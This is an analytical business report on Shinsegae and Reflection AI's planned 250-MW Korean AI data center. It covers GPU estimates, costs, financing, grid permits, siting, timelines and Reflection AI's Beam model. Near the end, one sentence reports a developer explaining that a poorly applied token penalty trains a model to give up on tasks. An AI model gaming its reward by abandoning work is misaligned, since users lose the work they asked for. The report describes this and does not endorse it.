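Lotte's AI projects are mostly small and practical. The drinks maker Lotte Chilsung has an agent that looks for new buyers abroad and studies each country's market and rules. Employees check the results. The company says the agent cut research time from more than 50 hours to about three. Lotte Mart, the group's supermarket chain, uses image-recognition or similar deep-learning software to sort fresh produce by sweetness, ripeness and internal condition. The online shop Lotte On suggests clothes based on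 a customer's tastes, and another company in the group is testing whether a humanoid robot can help customers in convenience stores.

Shinsegae and Lotte both use AI in their shops to serve customers and save staff time, but Shinsegae also wants to supply AI infrastructure to others. Lotte can stop a failed project at little cost and switch to better models as they appear, though its rivals can buy similar tools. Shinsegae could earn money from other companies' use of AI, but only if it finds companies that want its infrastructure. Neither group has published figures showing which approach has done more for its profit.

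Large retailers abroad have also taken different routes. 김 and 강 (2026), in *이마트 VC 투자 80%가 AI…정용진의 빨라지는 투자시계*, compared Shinsegae with Walmart, which is introducing a shopping agent, Sparky, and an agent for its merchandisers, Wally. Walmart also works with the robotics company Symbotic to automate its warehouses. The French chain Carrefour set up an 80 million euro venture fund in 2022 to invest in AI and digital retail. Amazon is pursuing investments of $18 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI, but it already has a vast cloud business. Walmart's and Carrefour's projects are closer to Lotte's than to a 250-MW data center.

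### Pacific Alliance Ventures

Shinsegae is also buying stakes in AI companies through a US venture capital firm, Pacific Alliance Ventures (PAV). E-mart's American retail holding company, PK Retail Holdings, set up PAV in 2024. In January 2026 E-mart took over all the shares of PAV's parent company, which put the foreign investments under E-mart's direct management. Chung is PAV's chairman.

PAV has chosen to invest in 25 companies, about 20 of which work on or with AI, according to 김 and 강. The 80 percent in their headline is a share of the companies, and the share of the money could be quite different. The portfolio includes Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. PAV has also invested in Cast AI, which helps companies use cloud computing more efficiently, and Science Corp.,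 which develops links between brains and computers.

Reflection AI is also in the portfolio. 김 and 강 don't give the date or size of the investment, both of which would help explain the data center deal. Reflection AI's valuation rose so steeply during 2025 that the same sum would have bought a far larger share in March than in October. The date would also show whether Shinsegae had already invested in Reflection AI when it chose the company as its partner.

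The holding gives Shinsegae a share in Reflection AI's success, including any profit from selling models or services to the joint venture. It also creates a conflict of interest, because Chung heads the group that would raise money for the data center and chairs the firm that owns shares in Reflection AI, its supplier. Lenders and E-mart's other shareholders therefore have reason to ask whether the joint venture will pay Reflection AI a fair price. A small stake would make little difference, but the group has not said how large the stake is.

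PAV's investment in Prometheus became public in December 2026. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and former Google executive Vik Bajaj started the company in November 2025 to automate the design and manufacture of complex products such as aircraft, cars and computer chips. According to *Shinsegae backs Bezos' Prometheus amid AI investment spree* (No, 2026), PAV invested in June, using its own capital and money from a fund it manages. The group did not disclose the amount or the size of its stake, citing an agreement with the fund's general partner, which makes the fund's investment decisions.

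The stake in Prometheus is probably tiny. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June at a valuation of $41 billion, and at that price E-mart's operating profit for all of 2025 would have bought about half a percent of the company. A group official told No that Shinsegae invests to find AI companies that can work with its businesses and to build its own AI capabilities. Reflection AI fits that aim better than Prometheus, whose software for designing aircraft has no obvious use in retail. Prometheus looks more like a financial investment, and perhaps a way for Chung to widen his contacts in the American technology industry.

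## What 250 megawatts would buy, what it would cost and who would pay

A 250-MW center could hold about 50,000 to 135,000 Nvidia GPUs. Including the chips, it would probably cost more than 10 trillion won, or about $7 billion. The partners have published neither a chip count nor a price, and E-mart could not pay that much out of its profits.

### From megawatts to GPUs

In March Shinsegae described a data center with a "power capacity of 250MW", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. The Korea Times wrote of 250 megawatts "of electricity". Neither these descriptions nor the partners' joint release makes clear whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers. "Power capacity" more naturally means the supply to the whole site, which is also the cautious reading because it leaves less power for computers.

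Whether the 250 MW includes cooling affects Shinsegae's claim that the center would be the largest in the country, existing or planned. BizHanKook pointed out that the internet company Naver plans to expand its center in Sejong to 270 MW. Shinsegae's claim could be true only if its 250 MW excludes cooling and Naver's 270 MW includes it, or if Shinsegae does not count Naver's site as an AI data center.

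If the 250 MW is for the whole site, about 179 MW would reach the computers at a power usage effectiveness of 1.4, the upper limit for the Gimpo center. Allowing 10 percent of that for storage, network equipment and ordinary servers leaves 161 MW for racks of GPUs.

A GB200 NVL72 rack draws 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs. Each GPU uses up to about 1.2 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the processors, network links and power equipment in the rack. At 120 kilowatts per rack, 161 MW could power about 1,340 racks, or 96,000 GPUs.

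The partners would probably buy newer racks by the time they have a building. Nvidia's later Vera Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs but draw roughly 200 kilowatts each. The table repeats the calculation for both racks and for different interpretations of the 250 MW figure, with the same 10 percent allowance.

| What 250 MW covers | Power for computers | GPUs in 120-kW racks | GPUs in 200-kW racks |
|---|---|---|---|
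| Whole site, with the same reserve as the Yongin center | 160 MW | 86,000 | 52,000 |
| Whole site, cooled as efficiently as Gimpo | 179 MW | 96,000 | 58,000 |
| Whole site, with very efficient liquid cooling (PUE of 1.2) | 208 MW | 113,000 | 68,000 |
| Computers only | 250 MW | 135,000 | 81,000 |

Each newer GPU does more work, so the lower counts in the last column do not mean less computing. Readers can therefore learn little about a data center from its GPU count unless the developer also names the chip.

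A rough check comes from another Korean project, SK Group and Amazon's planned 100-MW center in Ulsan, which would hold 60,000 GPUs according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center in*. At that ratio, a 250-MW center would hold 150,000 GPUs, more than any figure in the table. But 100 MW divided by 60,000 is 1.67 kilowatts, which is what each GPU in a GB200 rack uses before cooling. Either the 100 MW covers only the computers, or SK had chips in mind that use less power. The 150,000 figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

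Even 52,000 GPUs would be a lot for one Korean owner. South Korea has secured 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor are each due to receive 50,000 and Naver 60,000, according to 서.

### Estimates of the cost

The business daily Hankyung reported industry estimates that the project would cost more than 10 trillion won, which is at least 40 billion won per megawatt for 250 megawatts. Shinsegae has not confirmed the estimate. The Wall Street Journal gave only a rough figure of "billions of dollars".

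Comparing the project's cost with that of others is difficult because developers include different things in their totals. The 1.3-trillion-won center in Yongin costs 13 billion won per megawatt of grid supply. That probably covers land, a building, and power and cooling equipment but not servers, which tenants of Korean data centers usually bring themselves.

Plans that appear to include the chips cost several times as much. 서 puts the Ulsan center at about 7 trillion won. He gives its size as 100 MW to 1 GW, but that price makes sense only for the first 100 MW. Amazon itself plans to invest $4 billion there, or roughly 5.6 trillion won, according to Smart City Korea (2025), a government website. 서 also lists a state-backed national AI computing center, with 40 MW due in 2028 and a budget of 2.5 trillion won.

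The national estimates are in the same range. SK chairman Chey Tae-won argued in December 2025 that South Korea needed 20 GW of AI data centers within seven years, at a cost of 1,400 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Must Invest 1,400 Trillion Won in AI Infrastructure Within 7 Years* (2025). The government plans to raise national capacity to 18.4 GW by 2035 for more than 1,000 trillion won, Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) reported.

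| Project or plan | Cost (won) | Size | Won per MW | Chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongin center | 1.3 trillion | 100 MW | 13 billion | Probably not |
| Shinsegae, industry estimates | Over 10 trillion | 250 MW | Over 40 billion | Probably |
| Government plan for 2035 | Over 1,000 trillion | 18.4 GW | Over 54 billion | Probably |
| National AI computing center | 2.5 trillion | 40 MW | 63 billion | Probably |
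| Ulsan center | About 7 trillion | 100 MW | 70 billion | Probably |
| Chey's national estimate | 1,400 trillion | 20 GW | 70 billion | Probably |

The cost per megawatt is uncertain in two of these rows. If the government's 1,000 trillion won pays only for the last 10 GW of its plan, the cost rises to 100 billion won per megawatt. The national computing center's budget runs to 2030 and may pay for more than the first 40 MW, which would lower its cost per megawatt.

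The fivefold gap between Yongin and Ulsan is still too large for land prices or better cooling to explain, so most of it must be the cost of chips. Shinsegae's 250 MW would cost about 3.3 trillion won at Yongin's rate, and 13.5 to 17.5 trillion won at 54 to 70 billion won per megawatt.

Pricing the racks separately gives a total closer to Hankyung's. Nvidia does not publish prices, but analysts commonly estimate that a GB200 NVL72 costs about $3 million. At that price, the 1,340 racks calculated above would cost $4 billion, or about 5.6 trillion won. Adding 3.3 trillion for the site brings the total to nearly 9 trillion, before storage, networking between the racks and the extra cost of liquid cooling. So "more than 10 trillion won" is believable for a complete center, though perhaps low, and far too much for an empty building. The Wall Street Journal's phrase could describe either.

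All these figures exclude electricity and cover only the first set of chips. Owners often write off GPUs over about five years because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. At that rate, 5.6 trillion won of chips costs 1.1 trillion won a year, about three and a half times E-mart's operating profit in 2025.

### Ways to pay for a data center

The owners of a project like this usually pay part of the cost as equity, which buys them shares in the joint venture and is the first money lost if the project fails. The joint venture then borrows most of the rest.

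With a project loan, the joint venture borrows the money and repays it from the center's income. If that income falls short, the lenders can take the center, but they normally cannot demand money from the parent companies unless those companies have guaranteed the loan. If the center costs 10 trillion won and lenders provide 70 percent, the owners still have to find 3 trillion won, of which Shinsegae would owe 1.5 trillion if it held a half share. A new joint venture with no record of running data centers might have trouble borrowing even that 70 percent without a guarantee.

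Lenders would examine the customers most closely. 서 advises developers to sign up tenants before construction starts, because Korean supply and demand are hard to forecast and most data centers offer much the same service. In a "built-to-suit" project, the developer designs the building for one large tenant, usually a global cloud company. The tenant commits to a long lease and often pays a deposit or part of the rent in advance, which can help pay for construction. Shinsegae wants to be a cloud provider itself, so it would need many smaller contracts or one very large buyer of computing, such as the government.

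Lenders care so much about occupancy because the less customers use the GPUs, the more each rented hour must contribute to recovering the investment. If 96,000 GPUs cost 5.6 trillion won and last five years, and the data center costs 3.3 trillion won and lasts 20, the owners must recover about 1.3 trillion won a year, before interest, electricity and staff. That is about 2,200 won per hour of GPU use if customers rent the GPUs 70 percent of the time, and twice as much if they rent them 35 percent of the time. At the lower rate, a competitor with higher occupancy can offer a lower price.

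Leasing the chips would reduce the amount the partners must raise upfront. A finance company would buy the GPUs and rent them to the joint venture. Leasing usually costs more in the long run, and the venture would owe rent even without customers. Under a short lease, the finance company would bear the risk that the chips lose value quickly, but it would charge for that. 서 observes that shortages and high prices are already pushing GPU users from owning toward renting.

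Outside funds could also buy shares in the project. Telecom companies used to dominate Korean data centers, but 서 expects asset managers and other financial investors to rise from 23 percent of investors in 2024 to 63 percent in 2028. Shinsegae Property brought in outside investors for earlier Starfield malls, according to BizHanKook's *Will Chung Yong-jin's 'Responsibility Management' Pass Its First Test with 'Starbay City'?*. A fund that invests in shopping malls for the rent might well take a share of the data center building, but it would be less willing to own the GPUs.

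The South Korean government has been opening other sources of money. In February 2026 it approved changes that admit data centers to its private investment scheme, through which private companies finance infrastructure such as roads. The Asia Business Daily's *Building Data Centers with Public Funds and Sharing Returns* (2026) reported that infrastructure funds open to ordinary citizens might then be able to invest in data centers. The National Growth Fund is to put 150 trillion won into strategic industries over five years, more than 30 trillion of it in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Management Plan Announced* (2025). 서 lists that fund among the sources of money for the national AI computing center, so the fund does pay for data centers. It is harder to guess whether it would support one that runs an American company's models.

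Shinsegae and Reflection AI have announced only their planned joint venture, which could raise equity and borrow money. They have not announced a lender, an outside investor, a chip lease or a customer contract.

### E-mart's results in 2026

E-mart's third-quarter results, published on November 11, are mixed evidence of its ability to pay. The company's own stores did well. Their sales reached 5.1 trillion won, and their operating profit rose 46 percent from a year earlier to 166 billion won, according to *이마트, 3분기 별도 영업익 1660억 전년 동기比 46%↑* (선, 2026). The warehouse chain Traders had its best results ever.

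With the subsidiaries included, operating profit fell 69.6 percent to 46.1 billion won on sales of 7.49 trillion, a margin of about 0.6 percent. The Korean Starbucks business alone lost 45.3 billion won. On May 18, the anniversary of the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, it launched an online promotion called "Tank Day", a name that reminded many Koreans of the military's violent crackdown. It suspended the promotion within hours, Chung apologized, and the chain later skipped its usual summer promotion while it tried to win customers back, according to IANS's *Starbucks Coffee Korea operator Emart's Q3 net plunges 99.8 pc* (2026).

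Net profit was only 600 million won, down from 310.3 billion a year earlier. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the earlier figure was twice that year's operating profit, which usually points to a gain from outside the normal business. The Starbucks losses may fade, but the online shop SSG.com, which IANS named as another drag on earnings, has a more lasting problem because it competes with Coupang.

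E-mart's stores could therefore support some borrowing, but not enough for a project of this size. If a joint venture borrowed 7 trillion won at 5 percent interest, it would owe 350 billion won a year in interest, more than E-mart's entire operating profit in 2025. If E-mart held a majority stake, rating agencies would have to count that debt when judging how likely E-mart is to repay its own, and E-mart might pay more to borrow for its shops. A minority stake would avoid most of this, unless E-mart guaranteed the loans.

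### The separation from the department stores

The more profitable department stores could have helped pay for the data center, but the division of the group between Chung and his sister leaves their profits on her side. That division was in its last stage by November, according to 선.

The separation rules also limit what she could contribute. A new joint venture would almost certainly be unlisted, so if Shinsegae Inc. took a stake of 10 percent or more, it would create the kind of link the family is trying to remove. Shinsegae Inc. could still be a customer, but in practice the money would have to come from E-mart, its subsidiaries and outsiders.

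### Films, hotels and a theme park

Chung has committed money to other new businesses since he signed the memorandum. On October 6, 2026, the group announced that it would put $1 billion into Paramount Skydance's $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. *新世界、10億ドルを投資してワーナー買収に参加* (チョン, 2026) reports that Starfield Properties, a US subsidiary of Shinsegae Property, is investing through a vehicle called RB Tentpole and that the stake is less than 5 percent. The group hopes to use the two studios' characters and stories in its malls and a planned theme park, but such a small stake gives it little control over how the studios license them.

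The hotel venture with OKO Group is smaller. It plans to invest $500 million, or about 750 billion won, in hotels and residences under the luxury brands Aman and Janu, according to 조 (2026), in *글로벌 투자 늘리는 신세계그룹···국내유통업 뛰어넘는다*. The Asia Business Daily's *Jung Yongjin's Next Move* called this an initial investment, so more may follow. The $500 million covers the whole venture, so Shinsegae's share may be less.

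The theme park is the largest of these projects. It is part of Starbay City, a 9.5-trillion-won development in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, that also includes a Starfield mall, hotels and a golf course. Shinsegae missed a March 2024 deadline to start building, and the state water company that supplied the land charged it a 12-billion-won penalty. Shinsegae Property challenged the penalty in court, lost, and paid. In June 2026 a Hwaseong city official told BizHanKook that Shinsegae expected to break ground around the first half of 2027. The company said it had a funding plan for each stage but did not disclose the plans.

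The Starbay City theme park could make the data center harder to finance. Shinsegae Property, a wholly owned subsidiary of E-mart, is responsible for the park and would be the natural developer of the data center. Both projects need permits, a lot of construction money early on and patient investors. If the park and the first phase of the data center started at about the same time, they would compete for the same lenders' confidence in E-mart.

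### The 12 trillion and 1.4 trillion won in the November reports

Two sums in the Korean press in November 2026 are easy to mistake for the data center's budget. One is the "12 trillion won bet" in 김's headline. It probably combines Hankyung's 10 trillion won for the data center, 1.4 trillion for Warner Bros. and 0.75 trillion for the hotel venture, which add up to 12.15 trillion. Starbay City, Warner Bros. and the hotels fit nearly as well, totaling 11.65 trillion without the data center, but the first combination is more likely because the headline mentions AI.

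If this is right, the 12 trillion won mixes money that the group has committed with an outsider's estimate for a project that has no budget. The total would also not be a second source for the data center's cost, because most of it would be Hankyung's figure repeated.

The other sum is 1.4 trillion won. 선 reported that the group was trying to raise 1 trillion won of it from outside and warned that repaying this would be a burden. The sum is almost certainly the Warner Bros. investment, since 구 (2026), in *신세계, 워너브라더스 인수에 1.4조 투자*, converted that investment's $1 billion into the same amount. It should not count as evidence that Shinsegae has begun to finance the data center.

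The 1.4 trillion won investment gives some indication of how much cash the group has to spare. If the money is indeed for Warner Bros., the group needed outsiders to provide about 70 percent of it, even though the total is one-seventh of Hankyung's estimate for the data center. The remaining 400 billion won is more than E-mart's operating profit for all of 2025. The group would also have to repay the borrowed part while seeking loans for the data center.

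### Paying for a first phase

Building in stages makes the project look more manageable. If the first phase were 25 MW, a complete center would cost 1 to 1.75 trillion won, at 40 to 70 billion won per megawatt. The low end is less than the Warner Bros. investment. At Yongin's rate, about 325 billion won of the total would go to the site and building, almost exactly E-mart's operating profit in 2025. The joint venture could lease the chips instead of buying them.

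The cost per megawatt would probably be higher at first, because Shinsegae would want land and a grid connection with room to grow toward 250 MW and would have to pay for some of that before the later phases brought in any income. A small first phase would limit the loss if customers did not come. It would also give lenders contracts and occupancy figures to examine before they financed the rest.

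## The site, the electricity supply and the timetable, March to December 2026

By December 5, 2026, Shinsegae and Reflection AI had not announced a completed joint venture, a site, a building permit, a power contract or an opening date. Their own deadline for the joint venture was less than four weeks away.

### Progress since the signing

In March, the partners planned to set up the joint venture before Shinsegae consulted government agencies and local governments. On September 4, Lee reported, citing Shinsegae, that they were working on the joint venture and the site at the same time. 구 gave the same account on September 14.

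Searching for a site early makes sense. The utility cannot say whether it can supply a data center until it knows the location, and the partners can hardly agree on the value of their shares before they know what land and power the joint venture will have.

선 counted the project among Chung's new businesses on November 17, and 이데일리 wrote on December 4 that the group was still pursuing it alongside its investments in foreign technology companies.

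The partners could still meet their deadline, because registering a company in South Korea takes only days or weeks. Agreeing on who owns it, who pays for the chips and who controls it takes much longer. The joint venture may also need clearance from the Fair Trade Commission, which normally has 30 days to review such a deal and can extend the review by another 90. A company registered in late December might have almost no money, so the amount each partner pays in will be more informative than the registration date.

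Baxtel's *Reflection AI*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centers, describes a $6.8 billion joint venture at a named industrial complex, with a 2028 opening and expansions through 2032. It cites no source, and the cost looks like a conversion of the 10 trillion won that Hankyung reported. Shinsegae has not confirmed the location.

### What the site must offer

Shinsegae Property chooses sites for shopping malls, which need shoppers and roads. A data center needs a lot of electricity and few visitors, so some of the best sites for one would be poor sites for a mall.

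Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, is building a data center on 46,000 square meters in the southeastern city of Gumi. It will start at 60 MW and can grow to 120 MW, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. At the same ratio of land to full capacity, a 250 MW center would need about 96,000 square meters, or less with taller buildings. Land on that scale is expensive near Seoul, but a provincial industrial park could provide it.

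The electrical connection is harder to get. Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility that runs the grid, normally supplies customers of this size at 154,000 volts. The data center would have its own substation to lower the voltage, and preferably two separate lines from the grid, so that a failure on one would not cut the supply. If the nearest KEPCO substation has no spare capacity, KEPCO has to expand it or build a new line, often across land whose owners object.

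The center may need water for cooling. If 179 MW of the supply reached the computers and the center removed all their heat by evaporating water, it would use about 6,400 tonnes a day, roughly what 30,000 people use at home. Sealed cooling systems with fans use far less water but more electricity. 서 lists easier access to rivers, lakes and the sea as an advantage of sites outside the Seoul area.

Customers reach the center over fiber-optic cables. The site needs at least two cable routes, preferably from different telecom companies, because a digger can easily cut one. Provincial sites often have fewer routes.

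City and county governments issue the building permits, so local consent can decide whether a project goes ahead. Residents commonly object to noise and to electromagnetic fields from power equipment. 서 warns that such disputes can delay or stop projects in the crowded Seoul area, while developers elsewhere can more easily build away from homes. A finished data center also employs few people for its size, so a local government may want to know how else the town will benefit.

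### How much electricity the center would use

A center that drew 250 MW all year would use 2.19 terawatt-hours (TWh). KEPCO last raised its main industrial tariff substantially in October 2024, to an average of 182.7 won per kilowatt-hour for large customers. At that price, the electricity would cost about 400 billion won a year, or nearly $280 million.

The real bill depends on what the 250 MW covers and how busy the center is.

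| Assumption | Electricity per year | Bill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW for the whole site, running flat out | 2.19 TWh | 400 billion won |
| The same site at 80 percent of full power | 1.75 TWh | 320 billion won |
| 250 MW for computers alone, with a PUE of 1.4 | 3.07 TWh | 560 billion won |
| A first phase of 25 MW, running flat out | 0.22 TWh | 40 billion won |

Even in the 80 percent case, electricity would cost about as much as E-mart's 2025 operating profit. These are averages, and an actual bill varies with the season, the hour and the type of contract. KEPCO might charge a data center its general commercial rates, which are similar. A change of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would raise or lower the annual bill by about 22 billion won at full power.

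Customers would ultimately have to cover this bill. If the center held 96,000 GPUs and rented them out 70 percent of the time, electricity would add at most 680 won to each rented hour, on top of the 2,200 won needed to recover the cost of the chips and building. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because idle GPUs use less power than busy ones. Electricity would cost less than the chips, but enough for a cheaper supply to matter when customers compare prices.

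An average Korean household uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so 2.19 TWh would supply about 625,000 homes, close to the number of households in Gwangju, a city of 1.4 million people. The center would use more than 4 percent as much electricity as all of Seoul, which uses nearly 50 TWh a year, including its offices, shops and trains.

It would also be a large addition to the country's data centers. 서 reproduces an official forecast that their combined peak demand will rise from 0.6 GW in 2023 to 3.3 GW in 2030 and 6.2 GW in 2038. Shinsegae's 250 MW would be nearly 8 percent of the 2030 figure. The government's later goal of 18.4 GW of data centers by 2035 would require much more grid capacity than this forecast implies.

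### Permission to connect to the grid

South Korea generates much of its electricity on the coasts and uses much of it around Seoul. Construction of transmission lines between the two has fallen behind demand, partly because of opposition along their routes. The government has responded by making it harder for large electricity users to set up near the capital.

A developer starts by asking KEPCO whether it can supply a particular site. Since 2023, KEPCO has been able to refuse a new customer that wants 5 MW or more if the connection would threaten the grid's reliability. An application does not effectively reserve a place until KEPCO agrees to supply the power.

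The next step is the grid impact assessment, which the Special Act on the Promotion of Distributed Energy introduced in June 2024 for projects that need 10 MW or more. The developer submits a study of how the new load would affect the grid, and the energy ministry approves the project, asks for changes or turns it down. The ministry considers whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load, as well as non-technical matters such as the benefit to the local economy. Shinsegae would need the assessment even for a 25-MW first phase.

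Early pass rates were much higher in the provinces than in the Seoul area. Between August 2024 and June 2025, according to 서, the ministry examined 19 data center projects in the Seoul area and passed 4, or 21 percent. Elsewhere it passed 10 of 14, or 71 percent. These numbers are small and cover only 33 of the 195 applications the ministry had received. The published rates also do not separate large projects from small ones, so they do not show how a 250-MW project would fare.

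After approval, KEPCO and the developer sign a supply agreement and build the connection. The developer pays KEPCO a facility charge toward the cost of the new equipment. Data centers in certain areas outside the Seoul region get a 50 percent discount on this charge.

By 서's figures, data centers had asked KEPCO for 7,343 MW by 2027, but it expected to supply only 4,718 MW, or 64 percent. The real shortage is probably smaller, because some developers apply for several sites and build on one, and others want a power allocation mainly to raise the price of their land. But a serious developer still has to wait while KEPCO processes those applications.

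The government has been trying to make provincial sites more attractive. Its plans in early 2026 included tax support, more types of land where AI data centers could be built, and more favorable treatment in the grid assessment for projects outside the Seoul area. It also wanted to relax building rules that don't suit data centers because so few people work in them, such as the requirements for large buildings to have a certain number of elevators and to install works of art.

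Members of the National Assembly have also proposed special laws for AI data centers since 2025. The bills would speed up permits and exempt the centers from some electricity rules. One disputed idea was to let a data center buy power directly from a gas plant. Shinsegae has not said that its plan depends on any such exemption, and the timetable estimated in this section assumes none.

### Buying electricity directly

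Most Korean customers buy electricity from KEPCO at its published tariff. A center of this size would have other choices.

It could sign a direct power purchase agreement (PPA) with a solar or wind farm, which fixes a price for years ahead. The farm's electricity would normally travel over KEPCO's grid, which the buyer would pay to use. Matching all 2.19 TWh with solar power would take about 1.7 GW of panels, since a Korean solar farm produces on average about 15 percent of its maximum output. The panels' output would equal the center's use only over a whole year, and the center would still have to buy power from KEPCO or the market at night, when the panels produce nothing.

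Large users can also buy electricity on the wholesale market instead of paying KEPCO's retail tariff. This saves money when wholesale prices are below the tariff, but the buyer takes the risk that prices will rise and must stay in the market for at least three years. A sharp rise in gas prices could hurt a cloud company that had already promised its customers a fixed price.

The Distributed Energy Act created another option by letting the government designate special zones where local generators can sell directly to nearby customers. It also allows electricity prices to differ by region, which would favor places with surplus power if the difference were large enough. A discount of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would save a full-size center 22 billion won a year. That is small compared with the project's cost of 10 trillion won, but it equals about 7 percent of E-mart's operating profit in 2025.

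The site needs a grid connection under any of these contracts. A PPA determines who is paid for the electricity, but lines and substations still have to carry it there.

### Near customers or near power plants?

서 found that about 75 percent of the 93 private data centers operating in South Korea in 2024 were in the Seoul area. Banks, government offices and technology companies are there, as are most of the engineers a data center would want to hire. E-mart's headquarters is also in Seoul.

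Most power plants are outside the Seoul area. According to 서, Seoul generates only 10.4 percent of the electricity it uses, and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi 62.5 percent. Gangwon in the northeast, North Gyeongsang in the southeast and South Chungcheong on the west coast each generate more than twice what they use. But Ulsan, where SK and Amazon are building a 100-MW center, generates slightly less than it uses, so a regional surplus helps but isn't required.

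The size of Shinsegae's project makes it especially difficult to build near Seoul. 서 lists 21 private data centers due to open in the Seoul area between 2026 and 2031. Twenty are 66 MW or smaller, and the other is an Amazon center listed at 650 MW. According to Baxtel, LG is also developing a 200-MW center in Paju, about 31 kilometers north of Seoul. Large projects near the capital are therefore possible, but they would probably be much harder for a newcomer without a power allocation.

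Distance from customers matters less for AI than for some other services. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the round trip to a data center 400 kilometers away takes about 4 milliseconds, plus some delay from network equipment. A language model often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin an answer, so a user would not notice the extra delay. Distance matters even less for training a model, since nobody is waiting for a reply.

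Some customers need a nearby center. A bank that copies every transaction to a second site before confirming it would notice a few extra milliseconds, and the same delay can greatly slow programs that exchange many small messages with a database. Shinsegae could serve these customers from a small facility near Seoul, perhaps the existing Gimpo center, and put most of its GPUs in the provinces. The partners have not announced such a plan.

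Developers have already begun to move away from the Seoul area. Of 36 data centers at the planning stage in 2024, 83 percent were outside it. According to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026), GS Group cited abundant local power generation when it chose the east coast city of Donghae for its center.

However, data centers planned outside the Seoul area do not always get built. In 서's breakdown of private projects, 71.1 percent of those outside the Seoul area were still only plans, compared with 11.5 percent of those in it. Local governments were promoting 28 projects, most of which had no confirmed power capacity, and design changes or funding trouble had delayed some. A supply agreement with KEPCO is therefore more useful to Shinsegae than a mayor's support.

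A provincial site looks more likely for the full 250 MW. It would be somewhat farther from customers, but Shinsegae would have a better chance of getting the electricity, and most AI work can be done at that distance. A site near Seoul would be more plausible if Shinsegae bought a project that already had its power approved, or if the first phase were small.

### When the center could open

Other Korean projects show roughly how long a first phase takes. When Samsung SDS announced its Gumi investment in January 2026, it already had a site and a memorandum with the city and province. The city approved the project in late August, and construction had begun by early November, about ten months after the announcement. In Donghae, GS broke ground on November 28 and plans to open its first 100 MW in 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026).

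| Project | First phase | Construction start | Planned completion or opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK and Amazon, Ulsan | 100 MW | August 2025, as planned | 2027 | IEEE ComSoc |
| KT Cloud, Ansan | 50 MW | October 2026 | 2029 | Baxtel |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 MW | By early November 2026 | End of 2028 | Nam |
| GS, Donghae | 100 MW | November 2026 | 2028 | Voltgrid News |

The companies aim to complete construction in roughly two years, or closer to three in KT Cloud's case, and most of the buildings are at an early stage. Shortages of transformers, cables and high-voltage switches, which 서 describes as a worldwide problem, could delay any of these projects.

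If Shinsegae announced a site in early 2027 and moved as fast as Samsung SDS has in Gumi, construction could start around the end of that year. Two years of building would put the opening at the end of 2029 or in early 2030. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the partners settle the joint venture and its financing while they apply for permits, that the project passes the grid assessment the first time, and that KEPCO can connect the data center without a major new line.

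Buying a site that already has permits and power could save close to a year. According to Baxtel, the developer NFD Korea has construction permits and a KEPCO power agreement for a planned 300-MW campus in Dangjin, south of Seoul. Nothing indicates that Shinsegae is interested in that campus, but a similar purchase could allow a first phase to open in early or mid-2029. Baxtel's entry for the Shinsegae project suggests a 2028 opening. To meet that date, the partners would have to start building almost immediately or put their first GPUs in an existing building.

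Expanding an existing data center is easier than building a new one. In July 2026, Naver and Nvidia announced plans to increase the AI capacity of Naver's Sejong center from 55 to 200 MW by 2028 (NVIDIA, 2026). The center is already operating, and Naver has the land and staff there.

The need for a new transmission line could delay Shinsegae's project the most. KEPCO can take many years to plan and build one, longer than it takes to build the data center itself, and this would push the opening into the 2030s. 서 describes grid permits, which now take years in major markets, as the biggest bottleneck for new data centers there.

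If a 50-MW first phase opened in 2030 and the partners added 50 MW every year, they would reach the full 250 MW in 2034. They could go faster if customers were waiting and the power was available. In 2034 the first phase's GPUs would be four years old, close to the age at which many owners write them off, so the partners might have to replace them while finishing the last building.

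## Reflection AI's models and Nvidia's takeover talks in 2026

Reflection AI released its first large model, Beam, in October 2026, seven months after it signed the memorandum with Shinsegae. The company can now supply the kind of software it promised, but Beam scores well below the best open-weight models, and Reflection AI has never run its own data center. The Financial Times also reported in October that Nvidia might buy Reflection AI. A takeover could give Shinsegae a different partner.

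### What Beam is

Beam is a text-only language model for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. Reflection AI unveiled it on October 5 and published the weights on October 16. The company's plans had been more ambitious in February, when its co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*).

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them, less than 5 percent, to process each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides most of the model into groups of parameters, and a small router picks a few groups for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory. Beam can take in up to a million tokens at once, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026).

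Reflection AI first trained Beam to predict the next token in 23.8 trillion tokens of text and code, which took just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. A later stage used 10,500 GPUs for another four weeks. Beam attempted tasks more than 100 million times, and the training software rewarded good results and penalized unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou said that applying the penalty badly trains a model to give up on the task, because that uses the fewest tokens. He said a very large amount of training overcame this.

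Short answers matter because customers pay for every token. In Marshall's example, fixing a software bug costs 2 cents with a model that is priced at $2 per million tokens and uses 10,000 of them, but 3 cents with a model that is half the price and uses 30,000. Using fewer tokens per task also lets a data center owner serve more customers with the same GPUs.

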